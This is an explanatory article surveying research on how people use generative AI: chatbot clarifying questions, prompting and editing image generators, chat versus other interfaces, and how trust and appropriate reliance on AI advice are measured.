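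The study also can't show whether questions are worth asking overall, because it held the number of errors fixed. As a rough calculation, suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are faulty without questions. If people accept 39% of these, they accept about eight. If they accept 52% with questions, only 15 answers could be faulty for that number to stay the same. Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of the faulty answers just to offset the lighter scrutiny.

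This assumes that the acceptance rates would hold outside the experiment, where two thirds of the answers were faulty and nobody was actually going to New York. Whether questions prevent that many errors also depends on what they are about. Asking Anna whether she prefers a quiet hotel doesn't ensure that the model adds the fee to the room price.

Zheng and colleagues propose that the software run extra checks on the parts of an answer it asked the user about, and show which requirements it has checked. Until chatbots do this reliably, Anna can write down her firm limits before she starts and check the finished plan against them, including the parts she discussed with the chatbot.

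## How do people get the picture they want from an image generator?

Anna also wants a poster for her street's summer party, with a long table, paper lanterns and neighbours of all ages. She would struggle to describe everything she imagines, such as how closely people sit together or how dark the evening is. But she can see within seconds whether a picture comes close, which she couldn't do with the travel plan. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which a user types a prompt, looks at the result, changes the prompt a few times, and then accepts a picture or gives up.

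How well an image generator works for someone depends on whether they already have a picture in mind. For *PromptMap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched six frequent users of image generators, four of them professional artists. *PromptMap* distinguishes exploring, where people have a vague goal and look for inspiration, from production, where they know what they want before they start.

An unexpected result can be welcome or a failure. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo-editing experiment in which one participant asked for a grass background, got a Swedish lake and was delighted. Another participant wanted a green boat, but the boat didn't turn green.

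### Editing by conversation

With older image generators, changing the prompt usually produced a new picture. If Anna liked everything except the lanterns, she could describe them differently, but the neighbours would probably change too. Some tools let users brush over one region and describe what should replace it. Current models can take the existing picture as part of the prompt, so Anna can type "make the lanterns red" and expect the rest to stay the same. *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the aim as changing pictures without rebuilding them from scratch.

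OpenAI has released two updates of this kind in recent months. In September, it promised more reliable editing over several rounds and better preservation of the people and things in a user's photos (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). In November, it promised that characters, products and brand details would stay consistent during editing, and reported use of 4 billion images a week (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). These are the company's claims about its own product, but extra rounds would clearly take less time and effort if editing were faster and more precise.

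After an edit, the user also has to check the parts of the picture that were meant to stay the same. Anna will naturally look at the lanterns after asking for red ones, and may miss a changed face at the end of the table. Wen and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had made posters with ChatGPT's earlier image models, GPT-Image-1 and 1.5. Ten called the editing unpredictable. Some said ChatGPT had changed things they wanted to keep, and others said it had ignored specific instructions or made them describe the whole picture again. One participant started adding "do not change the previous elements, only add" to requests. The newer models may do better, but it still makes sense to save a good version before asking for a change and compare the two afterwards.

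### Old prompts on a new model

Each new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so habits learned on the old one may hold users back. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this in December 2023, when DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's new image generator and DALL-E 2 was the previous one (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2025). Both are now several generations old, so the exact numbers are out of date.

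The researchers gave each of 1,893 people one of 15 target pictures and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model rewriting their prompts, and didn't tell them which they were using. The generators didn't store earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture.

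To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it. A program called CLIP turned the target and each picture into a long list of numbers representing its content and appearance. The score was the average cosine similarity between the pictures' lists and the target's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. DALL-E 3's users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2's, a small gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

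DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer prompts, and the gap grew over the ten attempts. The extra words don't seem to be padding, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the prompts in both groups.

The gain could therefore have come from the better model, from the changed prompts, or from both. To find out, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts again on both models. The table gives the scores relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

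| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | starting point | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The old prompts gained 0.0084 when only the model changed, which is 51% of the total gain. The other 49%, about 0.008, is the difference between the two groups' prompts when both ran on DALL-E 3.

This split depends on the order of the steps. If the prompts change first, using the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 adds only 0.0020, or about 12% of the total gain, and changing the model then adds the remaining 88%. The experiment therefore shows that the new prompts helped much only on a model that could follow them, and that people would have missed about half the benefit of the upgrade if they had kept writing as before. It doesn't show that users and models contribute equally to a good picture.

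Changing their prompts seems to have helped strong and weak performers alike, though the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two groups. It also didn't test which changes mattered. If Anna has a saved prompt that worked on last year's model, she should try adding the details the old model ignored.

### Hidden rewriting

In the third group, the language model GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts without their knowledge before the prompts reached DALL-E 3. This rewriting was the default when software developers connected their programs to DALL-E 3. The third group beat DALL-E 2's users by 0.0069, compared with 0.0164 for the participants whose prompts reached DALL-E 3 largely unchanged. Rewriting removed 58% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%.

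When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The rewriting was meant to make pictures better in general, but the participants needed a faithful copy of a target image. Adding a vase of flowers to a picture of a bare table, for example, might improve the picture but make it a worse match for the target.

Someone exploring ideas might welcome the vase, though the experiment didn't test that. But hidden rewriting can make trial and error less informative for anyone. If Anna changes one word and gets a different picture, she can't tell whether her word or the rewriter's additions caused the change. She can ask the chatbot to use her exact wording, though this may not fully work. The researchers gave DALL-E 3 a similar instruction for the second group, which greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't stop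 it.

### Words, marks and sliders

Some changes to a picture are easier to draw than to describe. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, asked 30 designers and design students to edit pictures in three ways. The first was to brush over a region with a mouse and type an instruction. The second was to draw arrows, circles and short notes on the picture with a pen. The third combined the two. With each method, participants made seven changes, such as adding an object, changing a pattern or moving something, to match a target picture.

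Pen marks were faster than text for spatial edits. Asking for an object to be turned took 16.9 seconds with marks and 30.3 seconds with text, measured from the first stroke or keystroke to submission. The times did not differ significantly for adding objects or changing shapes or patterns. Participants preferred text for overall style and lighting, and for naming familiar things. One said she would write "golden retriever" because the AI could depict the dog better than she could sketch it.

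When participants could choose, 27 of the 30 used both methods to add an object. Anna could do the same by circling an empty seat at the table and typing "an old man in a straw hat".

Part of the speed difference may come from using a pen instead of a mouse. Nobody rated the finished pictures, so it is unclear whether the marks led to better edits or only to quicker requests. OpenAI has since added a drawing tool called Sketch to ChatGPT.

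Neither method settles what a vague request means. "More dramatic" might mean stronger contrast, different lighting or other colours. Amin and colleagues built Atelier, an editor that responds to such requests with adjustable controls. If a user types "make the leaves pop", it offers one control for the contrast of the leaves and another for crisp detail, each with a suggested setting.

Twelve experienced photo editors tried Atelier with and without these suggestions, and 11 preferred having them. They made 26 manual adjustments a minute with the suggestions and 11 without, so they weren't just accepting what Atelier proposed. Yet they felt less in control with the suggestions. Based on the interviews, one possible reason is that they often couldn't tell why Atelier had chosen particular controls and values.

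### Questions in pictures

A user who is still exploring may not know what to type or draw. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes APE, a program that asks questions and shows the possible answers as pictures. In the paper's example, a hiker types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks what the main element should be and shows mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks on the mountain and gets the next question. APE generates the pictures for each question from the same seed, so they differ mainly in the feature it is asking about.

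APE tries to ask the question whose answer will help most. A language model first generates many complete descriptions of pictures that fit the user's answers so far. For each open feature, such as style or lighting, APE uses these descriptions to estimate the probability *p* of each option. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. If one option has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. APE multiplies each feature's entropy by a weight for the feature's effect on how well the image matches the user's wishes, and asks about the feature with the highest result. It therefore skips questions whose answers are nearly certain or hardly matter.

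In a test with 128 people, half used APE and half typed and revised their own prompts. Each person chose what to create within a given category, such as a logo or a room. APE's users rated their images 19.8% higher for matching what they intended (21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2), and the two groups reported similar workloads. APE's users found only about half of its questions useful.

Users gave these ratings, and some of the improvement may come from feeling understood, an effect that questions also had in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. But APE also did well when a language model played the user and the researchers compared the results with reference pictures. On 29 professional design tasks, its pictures scored 12% and 30% higher on two measures of similarity than pictures made from the original prompts. Automatic rewriting without questions helped little, since it gets no new information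 from the user.

### Getting stuck on the first idea

People can get stuck on a first picture, a problem researchers call design fixation. Wen and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a program called HAICo that shows a grid of different ideas before it makes a poster. The 24 participants, none with formal training in art or design, made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT, on themes such as spending less time on phones. They pursued an average of 2.9 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. Five raters, who didn't know which program had made each poster, rated HAICo's posters 3.2 out of 5 for novelty and ChatGPT's 2.4. The HAICo posters were also more varied, but the raters didn't find them significantly more effective at promoting their message.

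HAICo supplied many of the ideas, so the extra novelty may have come from the program rather than from users letting go of their first thoughts. Users can also get stuck on suggestions. One of the photo editors who tried Atelier said he got hooked on its suggestions and "used my brain a little less". Still, Anna can easily try the basic method by asking a chatbot to describe ten different poster ideas before she requests a picture. A few participants who used HAICo first did something similar when they moved on to ChatGPT.

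Exploring also requires a way back to earlier attempts. The artists Guo and colleagues observed often reached a dead end after many prompts and struggled to find the point where they wanted to branch off. The researchers' program, PromptMap, shows the attempts as a tree, with each prompt branching off from the one it modifies. It can also arrange variations in a grid, for example with a pig and a sheep in the columns and the styles of Disney and Paul Klee in the rows, so the effect of each change is easy to see. Eight experienced users found this clearer than the usual list, but they tried it for only about 25 minutes, with a researcher's help, and the study didn't measure whether they made better pictures.

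### When to trust a picture

For the party poster, Anna mostly needs fidelity, which means the picture shows what she asked for. In the APE experiment, people who typed their own prompts complained that pictures had the wrong number of people or didn't match their instructions. Anna can find such mistakes by checking the picture against each item in her request instead of judging the overall impression.

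Anna also needs to look for details the generator added by default, which are harder to spot because the prompt doesn't mention them. The picture might have a wine glass at every place, including the children's, or show a much grander street than hers.

False details matter most when people will use the picture to learn something. If Anna adds a small map showing where to park, the generator may draw neat streets and clear labels but put the car park on the wrong side of the church. Guests who followed the map would go the wrong way, even though it matched her request.

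The experiments above give little evidence about this danger, because they judged pictures by how well they matched the user's wishes or a target picture. Their automatic scores could also miss such errors. Wen and colleagues tested APE with an image model that was poor at producing readable text. They warn that APE's similarity scores for tickets may mostly reflect whether the picture shows a ticket, so a ticket with the wrong date could score well. Better lettering can make the problem worse for readers, because a wrong street name is harder to notice when it is neatly written than when it is garbled.

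Anna should start from a real map and check every label, number and position against it. She should check them again after each edit, even if she only asked for a different background colour.

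## Is chat the right interface?

Anna is writing a six-page report on the street party for the council, which helped pay for the party. She wants to cut the section on costs by half and make the introduction warmer, without changing the other pages. She could ask a chatbot, use an editor with AI functions, talk to a voice assistant, or let a program offer help while she writes. Experiments comparing these options suggest that chat works well for simple requests, and that people edit faster when they can select what they want to change. Few of the experiments tested whether users noticed the model's mistakes.

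### Revising a report by chat

Anna needs almost no training to use chat. She can type a request as she would say it to a colleague, including requests that no word processor has a menu for, such as asking what the council might object to. If the chatbot misunderstands her, she can reply "No, keep the catering figures". Chat can also help people who struggle with ordinary search. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which a conversational search tool helped people with low literacy find health information that they couldn't find with a conventional search engine.

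The difficulties begin when the answer arrives. The chatbot may send back all six pages, leaving Anna to work out what it changed. To correct one sentence, she has to describe where it is, for example "the second sentence of the paragraph about the marquee". If she asks for three versions of the introduction, they appear one below the other, so she has to scroll to compare them. She may never learn that the chatbot could make a table from her receipts, because nothing on the screen shows that option. A bad revision stays in the conversation, where it can make the model's later answers worse, as Laban and colleagues' experiments showed.

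Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023), in *DirectGPT*, add that prompts are hard to reuse. A typed request usually names both an action and the thing to change, so Anna has to rewrite it for every paragraph. One participant in their experiment said checking whether ChatGPT had changed only the right words was "basically impossible".

### Chat compared with buttons and charts

Dizon and colleagues tested whether a chat assistant makes ordinary software quicker to use. They gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a program for managing a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the usual pages and buttons. The other two groups also had a chat assistant, and one of them was told to use it as much as possible.

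The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 10.0 for the group without the assistant. But both groups took about the same time per job (47 and 48 seconds), and the differences in time between the three groups were not significant. Typing a request, waiting for the answer and checking it may have taken up the time the students saved by clicking less.

The students sent the assistant about as many messages when deleting records as when only looking something up, so they didn't clearly use it less for risky jobs. Use varied far more between students than between jobs. The study measured effort and speed but not mistakes, so it can't show whether handing deletions to the assistant was wise. Dizon and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the assistant, such as a preview of the change, because users may not hold back on their own.

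Correctness was one of the outcomes in Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. They gave 134 people who make decisions in industry either a chatbot or a dashboard, which is a screen of charts and tables. Both gave access to data about a factory. Participants completed three tasks, each requiring them to combine more information than the one before. The table gives their average scores out of 100:

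| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93 | 86 |
| Middle | 87 | 83 |
| Hardest | 47 | 50 |

The difference was statistically significant only on the easiest task, and not overall. People using the chatbot found the work less demanding and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. The hardest task always came last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

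This is probably because a chart keeps many facts in view at once, while a chatbot presents them one message at a time. Anna could safely ask a chatbot which item in her budget cost the most, since she can check the answer in seconds. If she is choosing next year's caterer by price, punctuality and complaints, she would probably do better with a table. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people can ask questions in words and inspect the data behind the answers.

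### Keeping the report on the screen

The simplest improvement for Anna is to put her report in a separate pane beside the chat. She can edit the report herself or ask the model to change it, and the current version stays in one place. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions two products with such workspaces, OpenAI's Canvas and Claude's Artifacts.

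In a shared document, Anna still has to find the changes herself unless the editor marks them. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviews 60 papers on giving users more control. One of those papers describes an editor that alerts users when the model adds new content and helps them check it with a web search. The alert would help Anna if the model added an attendance figure she never wrote. But Belosevic notes that it is often unclear whether people benefit from such checking tools or ignore them.

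DirectGPT goes further by letting users point at what they want to change. If Anna selects the section on costs and types "half as long", the program sends the model the rest of the text for context but replaces only the selected part, so the other pages stay the same even if the model follows instructions badly. She can also drag a phrase into her prompt to show what she means by "this". Each prompt becomes a button, so she can apply "half as long" to another section with a click.

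Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model. Twelve people with experience of programming and ChatGPT used each program to edit text, code and simple drawings.

| Average per task | DirectGPT | ChatGPT copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |
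| Participants' rating of how close they came to the target (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The ratings improved most for text and hardly at all for code. Some participants explained that code is easier to describe, since a phrase like "the first inner loop" identifies one exact place. A story or report has fewer places that are so easy to identify.

These results are promising for Anna's task, but the experiment favoured DirectGPT in two ways. Three of the four tasks in each set involved changing particular parts, which selection makes easier. Both programs also used GPT-3.5, an old model that often changed the wrong thing when it had only a description. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, which would reduce DirectGPT's advantage. Participants judged their own results, so the ratings don't show how many errors they missed.

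Selecting a passage keeps the model from changing anything outside it, but this can create inconsistencies. If the model corrects the total in Anna's section on costs, her summary on page one will still give the old total. When a figure changes, she should search the whole report for the old one.

### Turning prompts into controls

Anna may know that the introduction sounds wrong without knowing what to ask for. *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing program that turns parts of a prompt into cards beside the text. A card might have the title "Tone" and the value "formal". The program suggests cards based on the draft, and the user can request cards on a theme or make their own. Anna could change "formal" to "friendly" and click a button to have the model rewrite the text according to all the cards on the screen. The cards stay there, so she can see which instructions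 apply.

In a laboratory study, 18 people wrote an email or letter and a short story with PromptCanvas, and did the same with a chat program using the same model. On a questionnaire about support for creativity, they gave PromptCanvas an average of 82 out of 100 and the chat program 62. They also found PromptCanvas less mentally demanding and less frustrating. Ten of them then used an improved version for two weeks and gave it a similar score, though this second study had no chat program for comparison.

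Participants typed an average of 4 prompts with PromptCanvas and 11 with chat. With PromptCanvas they also created 8 cards for the email and 13.5 for the story, and had to read, choose and arrange them, so the prompt counts overstate how much less work it was. One participant thought the cards were unnecessary for short replies. The study measured what people felt and did, not whether their texts were better or more accurate.

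The cards have another drawback for Anna's report. PromptCanvas sends the whole text to the model and replaces it with the new version, so making the tone friendlier could also slightly change the figures on page four. DirectGPT would prevent this if she selected only the introduction.

### Interfaces made to order

A model can also build a new interface for each request. If Anna asks how the cost of next year's party depends on the number of guests, she could get a web page with sliders for guests and ticket prices instead of three paragraphs of explanation.

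*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system in which a language model writes the code for a page. The model receives long instructions on planning and designing the page, along with tools for searching and making pictures. Other software then fixes common faults before the user's browser displays the page.

The researchers took about 100 requests from a public site for comparing chatbots and showed two raters each pair of results. The raters preferred the generated web page to ordinary formatted text in 83% of comparisons and preferred the text in 14%. They preferred pages made by human developers for the same requests to the generated pages in 50% of comparisons, and preferred the generated pages in 35%. The ratings did not account for waiting time, because the raters saw finished pages, which could take a minute or two to generate. The generated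 pages sometimes contained coding errors.

Chen and colleagues built a similar system that drafts an interface, scores it against criteria written for the request, and revises it up to five times. They recruited 428 people to compare the results with chat answers to 100 requests that a language model had written. The generated interfaces won 84% of comparisons with Claude 3.7 and 69% with GPT-4o. Claude's answers were plainer than users would normally get, because the researchers had removed the separate documents and small programs that came with 26% of them.

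The lead was much smaller when 76 other people supplied requests they would normally make. They preferred the generated interface for 51% of these requests and the chat answer for 41%, with the rest tied. So people often like a generated interface, but it would be a poor default for everything they ask.

These preferences don't show that people understood the answers better or caught more errors. In Chen and colleagues' main study, 86.5% of comments about credibility and professionalism favoured the generated interface, although many users thought both answers were reasonable. The researchers warn that a polished appearance may make people overconfident in false information.

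Anna's party calculator could have this problem. If the model treats the price per table as a price per guest, every position of the slider will give a neat but wrong total. She should work out one case by hand before using it, preferably last year's party, because she knows what it actually cost.

A generated interface can also be hard to operate. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) analysed failures on 300 tasks in which a program played the user. Across four models, the program failed to use the interface successfully in 52% of the failures, and the action that followed had a wrong value in 44.5%. Real users might do better or worse, but raters who judge only how a page looks could miss both kinds of failure.

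### Voice and trust

Voice makes it easy to ask for something while doing something else. Anna could dictate a new opening for her report while walking home, but she would find it hard to check a six-page revision by listening to it, because she couldn't glance back at an earlier figure or compare two versions side by side.

The form of an answer may also affect how much people trust it. *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 people to look up health information by typing to a chatbot, speaking to an Amazon smart speaker, and speaking to a simple robot the researchers had built. All three used GPT-4. Each person used each device to answer three questions, such as what causes memory loss, and rated their trust in the information after each question.

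People trusted information from the text chatbot significantly more than information from the robot. Trust in information from the smart speaker didn't differ significantly from trust in either. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't show that people trust text and speech equally.

In interviews, participants said that text was more familiar and let them reread and compare information. The second reason has some merit, because text is easier to check. Familiarity is a weaker reason, because it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate. Sun and colleagues didn't assess the answers' accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the extra trust was deserved. Their robot also couldn't move, and its voice may not have suited its appearance, so people may react differently to a better robot.

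### Help that nobody asked for

All these interfaces wait for Anna to make a request. If she doesn't realize that her section on costs is confusing, a suggestion she didn't ask for could help her. But WEST and the Office Assistant had already shown how hard it is to choose the right moment for one.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied this problem in programmers' everyday work. They added an assistant called ProAIDE to a code editor made by JetBrains, the company where two of the researchers work. It offered suggestions for improving code at three moments, and developers could open the offer, dismiss it or ignore it. Fifteen developers completed the five-day study, which recorded 229 offers:

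| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed a set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After the developer made an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers were often ready to review their work when they committed changes, because a commit records the changes as a finished step. After rejecting an edit, they usually already knew what they wanted to do next, and one said another offer felt "like advertisement".

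Horvitz's rule for when a program should act helps explain why timing matters. An interruption is less disruptive at a natural break, so the program can be less certain that its help is wanted. Suppose an unwanted offer in mid-sentence hinders Anna as much as a useful one helps her. The program should then interrupt only if its offer is more than 50% likely to be useful. If an unwanted offer hinders her only a quarter as much when she has just finished a section, a chance above 20% is enough.

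A developer can open an offer without accepting the advice, and neither action shows that the advice was correct. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the assistant had presented a summary of his own changes as suggestions.

The developers also responded faster to suggestions they hadn't asked for, averaging 45 seconds compared with 101 seconds in chats they started. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the work better. But the timing ended when a developer accepted or copied the suggestion, and the study didn't check whether the code was right. The shorter time could also mean that the suggestions were simpler or that the developers examined them less carefully.

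### Three design rules on one screen

Two widely used sets of guidelines give designers more general advice. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, by Amershi and colleagues (2019), contains 18 rules for products that use AI. For that paper, 49 design practitioners checked the rules against 20 products. This tested whether the rules were clear and relevant, but not whether following them helps users catch errors. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, by Weisz and colleagues (2024), contains six principles for programs that generate content such as text and pictures. DirectGPT's screen illustrates three of the recommendations from these papers.

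One of the 2019 rules is to make mistakes easy to correct. DirectGPT has an Undo button that restores the text as it was before the last command. But if Anna shortens five paragraphs with one command and dislikes one of the results, Undo brings back all five originals. Masson and colleagues suggest marking the edits so that the user can accept or reject them, as with tracked changes in a word processor.

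Another rule is to make clear how well the system can do its job. In DirectGPT, the passages that the user has selected or mentioned pulse while the model is working. This shows Anna which passages her command refers to, but not how likely the model is to make a mistake in them. It can also mislead her about which text will change. If she types "shorten everything except this" and drags in the introduction, the introduction pulses even though it should stay the same. A more useful screen could compare the numbers in the old and new versions and show her that the cost of the marquee is missing from the new one.

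Another of the 2024 principles is that designers should allow for a model giving different results for the same request, for instance by showing several and pointing out the differences. DirectGPT shows one version at a time and highlights what the last command changed. To get a second short version of the costs section, Anna has to undo the first, run the command again and compare the new version with her memory of the old one. If the screen showed both versions side by side with the differences marked, she could see at once that only one mentions the council's grant.

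## What is the right amount of reliance?

Engineers faced this question with autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe people relying on machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when the automatic navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See attribute such failures partly to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do.

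Lee and See call trust calibrated when its overall level matches a system's ability. Trust also needs good resolution, meaning that it should rise and fall as much as ability does. If Anna trusts a chatbot almost as much on village bus times as on the capital of Peru, her trust has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to a function and a moment, such as finding opening hours while web search is on. Someone who correctly believes that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and applies that figure to every answer, is well calibrated but doesn't know which answers to doubt.

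### A friend and a stool

An older dispute is whether anyone can trust a machine at all. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) credits the philosopher Annette Baier with separating trust from reliance in 1986. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, but we don't feel betrayed if it breaks, because we never thought it had intentions. We may well feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. On this view, a chatbot is like the stool, so Anna can rely on it but can't trust it.

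Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions, but they keep the word "trust" because people treat AI as if it did. In their definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep a particular "contract", such as getting facts right or protecting their data, and they recognise and accept the risk that it won't.

The disagreement is about whether trust requires a partner who could really betray it. If trust is only a state of mind, a user who would feel betrayed by a chatbot trusts it. On the stricter view, that user has mistaken a tool for something that could betray them. People's tendency to attribute intentions to chatbots shows that they feel trust, but not that the feeling is appropriate. Even on the stricter view, Anna can trust or distrust the company behind the chatbot, since its staff have intentions.

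Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes that trust. Researchers can test this by measuring a user's trust, making the model worse, and measuring again. If Anna's confidence stays the same after someone switches off web search, it must come from something else, such as a polished interface. Her trust would then be unwarranted even if every answer she got was right.

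### Switching and holding firm

Measuring trust doesn't reveal much about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425).

To measure reliance, researchers look at people's decisions instead. They may count how often people's final answers agree with the model's, or how often people change their first answer to match it. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which measures how far people move towards the model's figure. If Anna expects 40 guests, the model predicts 60 and she settles on 55, she has moved three quarters of the way to the model's figure, so the weight is 75%. None of these measures shows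 whether relying on the model was wise.

A measure of appropriate reliance has to take into account who was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. One, used in ten experiments, counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This count can include mistakes that the model didn't cause. If Anna already believed that the museum opened on Mondays and the chatbot wrongly agreed, she would count as over-relying, although the chatbot hadn't changed her mind. Another approach, used in two experiments, assessed whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

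The other ten used a pair of rates from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants answer a question, see the model's advice and then give a final answer. The rates leave out every case in which the person and the model agreed at the start:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the model right.
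- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right and the model wrong.

Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Someone who judged the model's advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Those who got advice without explanations scored 29.6% for AI reliance and 71.9% for self-reliance, so they accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but someone who followed a random 30% of the advice would have scored 30% and 70%. The two rates show an ability to tell good advice from bad only if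 they add up to clearly more than 100%, and here they add up to 101.5%.

A single combined score can mislead in a similar way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If a model is usually right, people can raise such a score just by following it more often.

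### Sensible choices that turn out badly

All these measures judge reliance by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this can count a sensible decision as a mistake. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should clearly follow the AI, but the usual definition calls this over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Or suppose two people with identical records apply for a loan, the AI predicts that both will repay, and only one does. By the same definition, a loan officer who followed both predictions relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished the applicants beforehand.

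Grading by outcomes also ignores how good people's own answers are. Fok and Weld imagine two people who are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and otherwise use their own, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the second person still gets 45% of the answers wrong.

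Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than the person would. This expectation may rest on the AI's record or on the details of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, usually accept a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if a model's errors are random, people should always follow whichever performs better on average, themselves or the model. Their rates are meant for errors with a pattern that people could notice. But they also define appropriate reliance as a team result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Always following the better of the two can't meet that standard, even when no other strategy would do better.

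Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea of a sensible choice into a measure. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. The comparison uses these quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the model's answer.
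- The **rational baseline** is the score from always following the model or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- The **rational benchmark** is the average score of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the two answers case by case.

A person relies on a model appropriately when they follow it as often as an ideal decision-maker would. Following it more often is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

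Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did. The points it would lose are the *reliance loss*, caused by following the model too often or too rarely. Any further points the real person loses are the *discrimination loss*, caused by following the model in the wrong cases.

### One hundred questions

Suppose Anna and a chatbot both answer 100 questions about organizing events. The results are as follows:

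| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 50 |
| Only the chatbot | 30 |
| Only Anna | 10 |
| Neither (both give the same wrong answer) | 10 |

Anna alone scores 60 and the chatbot alone scores 80, so the rational baseline is 80. They disagree on 40 questions, of which the chatbot gets 30 right and Anna gets 10 right. If Anna follows the chatbot on a random 75% of these, she can expect to get 22.5 of its right answers and keep 2.5 of her own. With the 50 that both got right, her expected score is 75, which is lower than if she had followed the chatbot every time. If she instead follows it on exactly the 30 questions where it is right, she scores 90 with the same level of reliance.

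Counting her mistakes in the traditional way would lead to the wrong advice. If she follows the chatbot in a random 75% of their disagreements, she ends up with an average of 17.5 wrong answers that match the chatbot's and rejects 7.5 right ones. If she can't tell which disagreements the chatbot is right about, she should follow it more, because it is right in three out of four of them. The traditional count suggests that she should follow it less, because more of her mistakes match the chatbot's answers.

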